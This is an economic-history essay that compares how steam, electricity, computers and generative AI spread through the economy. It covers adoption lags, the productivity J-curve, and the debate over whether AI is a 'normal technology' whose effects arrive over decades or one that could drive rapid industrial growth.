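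Old factories lasted because an owner who has already paid for a factory will run it as long as its operating cost per unit is below the full cost of making the same unit in a new one. In an invented example, an old plant costs $90 per unit to run, while a new plant costs $75 to run plus $20 for the building and machines, a total of $95, so the owner keeps the old one. A newcomer who has to build something anyway compares $95 with $110 for an old-style plant ($90 plus the same $20) and chooses the new design. Similarly, Devine found that utilities sold electric drive much more easily to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power. One shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from line shafts until 1962.

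### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists have since called this the productivity paradox. Later figures make the paradox look less strange. Crafts used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to compare computing and communications equipment in the United States with steam in Britain.

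| Period | Growth in US output per hour | Part due to computing and communications |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% a year | 0.68 points |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.87 points |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 points |

Computers and communications equipment accounted for half of productivity growth while Solow was looking for their effect, and contributed more than steam did in its best period. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements. Without that adjustment, the computer figures would be about 0.2 points lower, still above steam's 0.41. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), an earlier comparison that also included electricity, suggested that the real puzzle was why people had expected more from computers, and sooner.

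Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered another explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they spend heavily on new processes, training and software. Statisticians count the work that goes into these investments but miss much of the value created, so they underestimate productivity growth. Later, when the investments raise output, statisticians overestimate productivity growth because they never counted much of what firms had invested.

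For example, suppose an economy makes $1,000 billion of goods a year and moves 2% of its workers into redesigning how firms use computers. Measured output falls to $980 billion for the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 2%. Once the redesign is complete, those workers return to their old jobs and output rises to $1,040 billion, so measured productivity rises by about 6%. If the redesign was worth the $20 billion of output given up for it, true productivity never fell and rose by 4% in total.

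Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. That suggests reorganising work around computers was a much larger project than buying them. The J-curve is less useful for forecasting, because a technology that will transform the economy and one that will disappoint can both leave productivity flat in their early years.

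### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, all from rich countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft estimates when a country adopted a technology from the shape of the growth in its use, which is steep soon after adoption and flattens later, rather than from records of first use. By this method, the United States adopted the steamship about 25 years after its invention, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The draft also finds that the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Lags were shrinking long before computers, and the trend was almost the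 same before and after 1950.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. They found an average lag of 41 years, with wide variation.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
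| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies account for most of the recent short lags. Solar power, electric cars and wind turbines took much longer, although they date from about the same time as the computer or shortly before. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and both remained too expensive for most buyers for decades. As with steam, much of the wait was for a better product, so these lags do not measure construction time. The estimates are also incomplete, because only 57% of country-technology combinations gave results precise and plausible enough to use.

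The date a technology is first adopted does not show how much people use it. Developing economies use the technologies in the study about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, even after adjusting for adoption dates. The figure for 4G is 135%, but the 4G data include everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy gradually, because people, organisations and institutions can adapt only so fast. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will arrive "over decades."

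Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their argument in four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt them, and organisations then change their processes, structures and rules. Real-world use also gives developers information they need for the next improvements. If that is right, slow adoption would delay better AI as well as its economic effects. For example, a hospital might not trust an AI system with a patient's treatment until it had seen the system work safely on thousands of other patients, which would take time.

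*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with them that adoption is slow where safety matters and that test scores often overstate AI's usefulness at work. But it objects that they use these points to play down AI's eventual impact.

Binder disputes the timescale and argues that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial boom. A few more years of adoption would hardly change the forecast, in Binder's view, because nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also thinks the spread of cars and trains is the wrong comparison, because AI able to do a person's job would arrive more like a skilled worker, who can read the manual, ask questions and use the equipment already there.

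Binder assumes a delay of "a few years", but a 40-year delay like electricity's would be twice the gap between 2030 and 2050. If each new group of factories had to reorganise before it worked properly, the delay would slow every doubling, as construction delays do. Firms could avoid this by solving the problem once and copying the solution.

The comparison with skilled workers is more persuasive. A competent engineer can suggest a better factory layout, which a motor cannot do. Economies have also absorbed large numbers of workers quickly. Between 1990 and 1994, immigrants from the former Soviet Union, many of them highly educated, increased Israel's population by about 12%. Yet many doctors and engineers had to take less skilled jobs at first, partly because they lacked Hebrew or a local licence. The inflow averaged only about 3% of the population a year, and Binder's boom would need to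 add workers far faster, along with equipment for them to use.

### Generative AI so far

Generative AI has reached users faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. It could spread in a way that a robot cannot because its users needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection, which had taken decades to build.

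Binder points out that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. American surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming support this for overall use. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. At work, however, it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer had at the same stage. Users reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours.

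Firms that use AI often use it lightly. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

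Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar pattern in Danish records for about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours barely changed. The study covered chatbots in 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than the AI agents now on sale. Companies that develop AI have adopted it much more deeply. According to Binder, their researchers have largely stopped writing their own code. These companies know the tools well, need no new buildings to use them, and can often check code by running it.

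National productivity figures are harder to interpret. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, and argued that the economy was reaching the rising part of the J-curve. Even if firms had turned all the time savings in the late-2024 surveys into output, those savings would account for about one year of that extra growth. Statisticians often revise recent figures, and output per hour can also rise for a while when firms stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. One good year is consistent with Brynjolfsson's explanation but is weak evidence for it. Either way, 2.7% is far below growth of 30% a year.

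### When the technology can do the installing

Steam engines, motors and early computers could not design the factories, write the software or work out what to change. People had to do that work, so how fast they learned limited the whole process. An AI system that could do this work would affect the four causes of delay differently.

| Cause of delay | Historical example | Conversion step? | Effect of AI that can do the engineering |
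|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the technology | Boilers for high-pressure steam | No | Faster design, though long tests remain |
| Building the supply | Railways, power stations, new machine tools | Yes | Modest until robots can do the building |
| Reorganising work | Placing machines in the order of the work | Yes | Faster planning and copying, though people still have to approve the changes |
| Keeping old equipment | Line shafts in use until 1962 | No | A larger saving from replacement |

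AI would probably reduce delays most by speeding up the reorganisation of work. American engineers spent about 30 years debating, at meetings and in journals, whether one electric motor should drive a group of machines or each machine should have its own, and each factory had to learn much of the answer for itself. AI systems could simulate many layouts before anyone moved a machine and share what one factory learned with every other factory the same day. But reorganising a factory would still interrupt production.

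Expert help alone did not remove past delays. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide the engineering and installation for free. This is close to what an AI installer might offer, and it probably helped. In 1909, electric motors still supplied only about a quarter of the power used to drive factory machinery nationally. That figure is a weak test of the offer because Detroit was one city. But the engineers could not supply machine tools that toolmakers had not yet redesigned or power stations that utilities had not yet built.

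Old equipment would probably matter less in a fast takeoff than it did for electricity, because new equipment would save more and growth would shrink the old equipment's share of capital faster. Group drive saved less than 1% of production costs, while a robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in months, even with the cost of integration. American manufacturers' capital grew by about 5.8% a year between 1899 and 1919. At that rate, plants built before 1899 would have taken 12 years to shrink to half of total capital, even if owners had kept them all. At Binder's main estimate of the growth rate, 0.59 a year, that would take 1.2 years, and after four years old plants would make up less than a tenth of the total. This calculation applies only once rapid growth has started, and existing factories would have to make the first machines.

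The history is a better guide to the order of events than to their timing. Manufacturers first used electric motors to turn the old shafts and only later redesigned the factory. Car makers are doing something similar when they put humanoid robots at workstations designed for people. Binder expects them to move beyond this, for example by mounting tools directly on a robot's arm instead of building hands to hold them. If the pattern holds, early robot installations will achieve less than the technology eventually can, and the larger gains will need new factories as well as new robots.

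The length of the delay is much harder to carry over to AI. Steam's 80 years included decades of work on boilers, and electricity's 40 included building a national power industry. Robots might pass through the same stages much faster, since AI can help with design and the power grid already exists, although it would need to grow. An AI system can also install itself in an office long before it can install a robot in a factory. Until robots can fit wiring, anchor machines and build power stations, electricians and construction crews will have to do that work, and their numbers will limit how much gets done each year.
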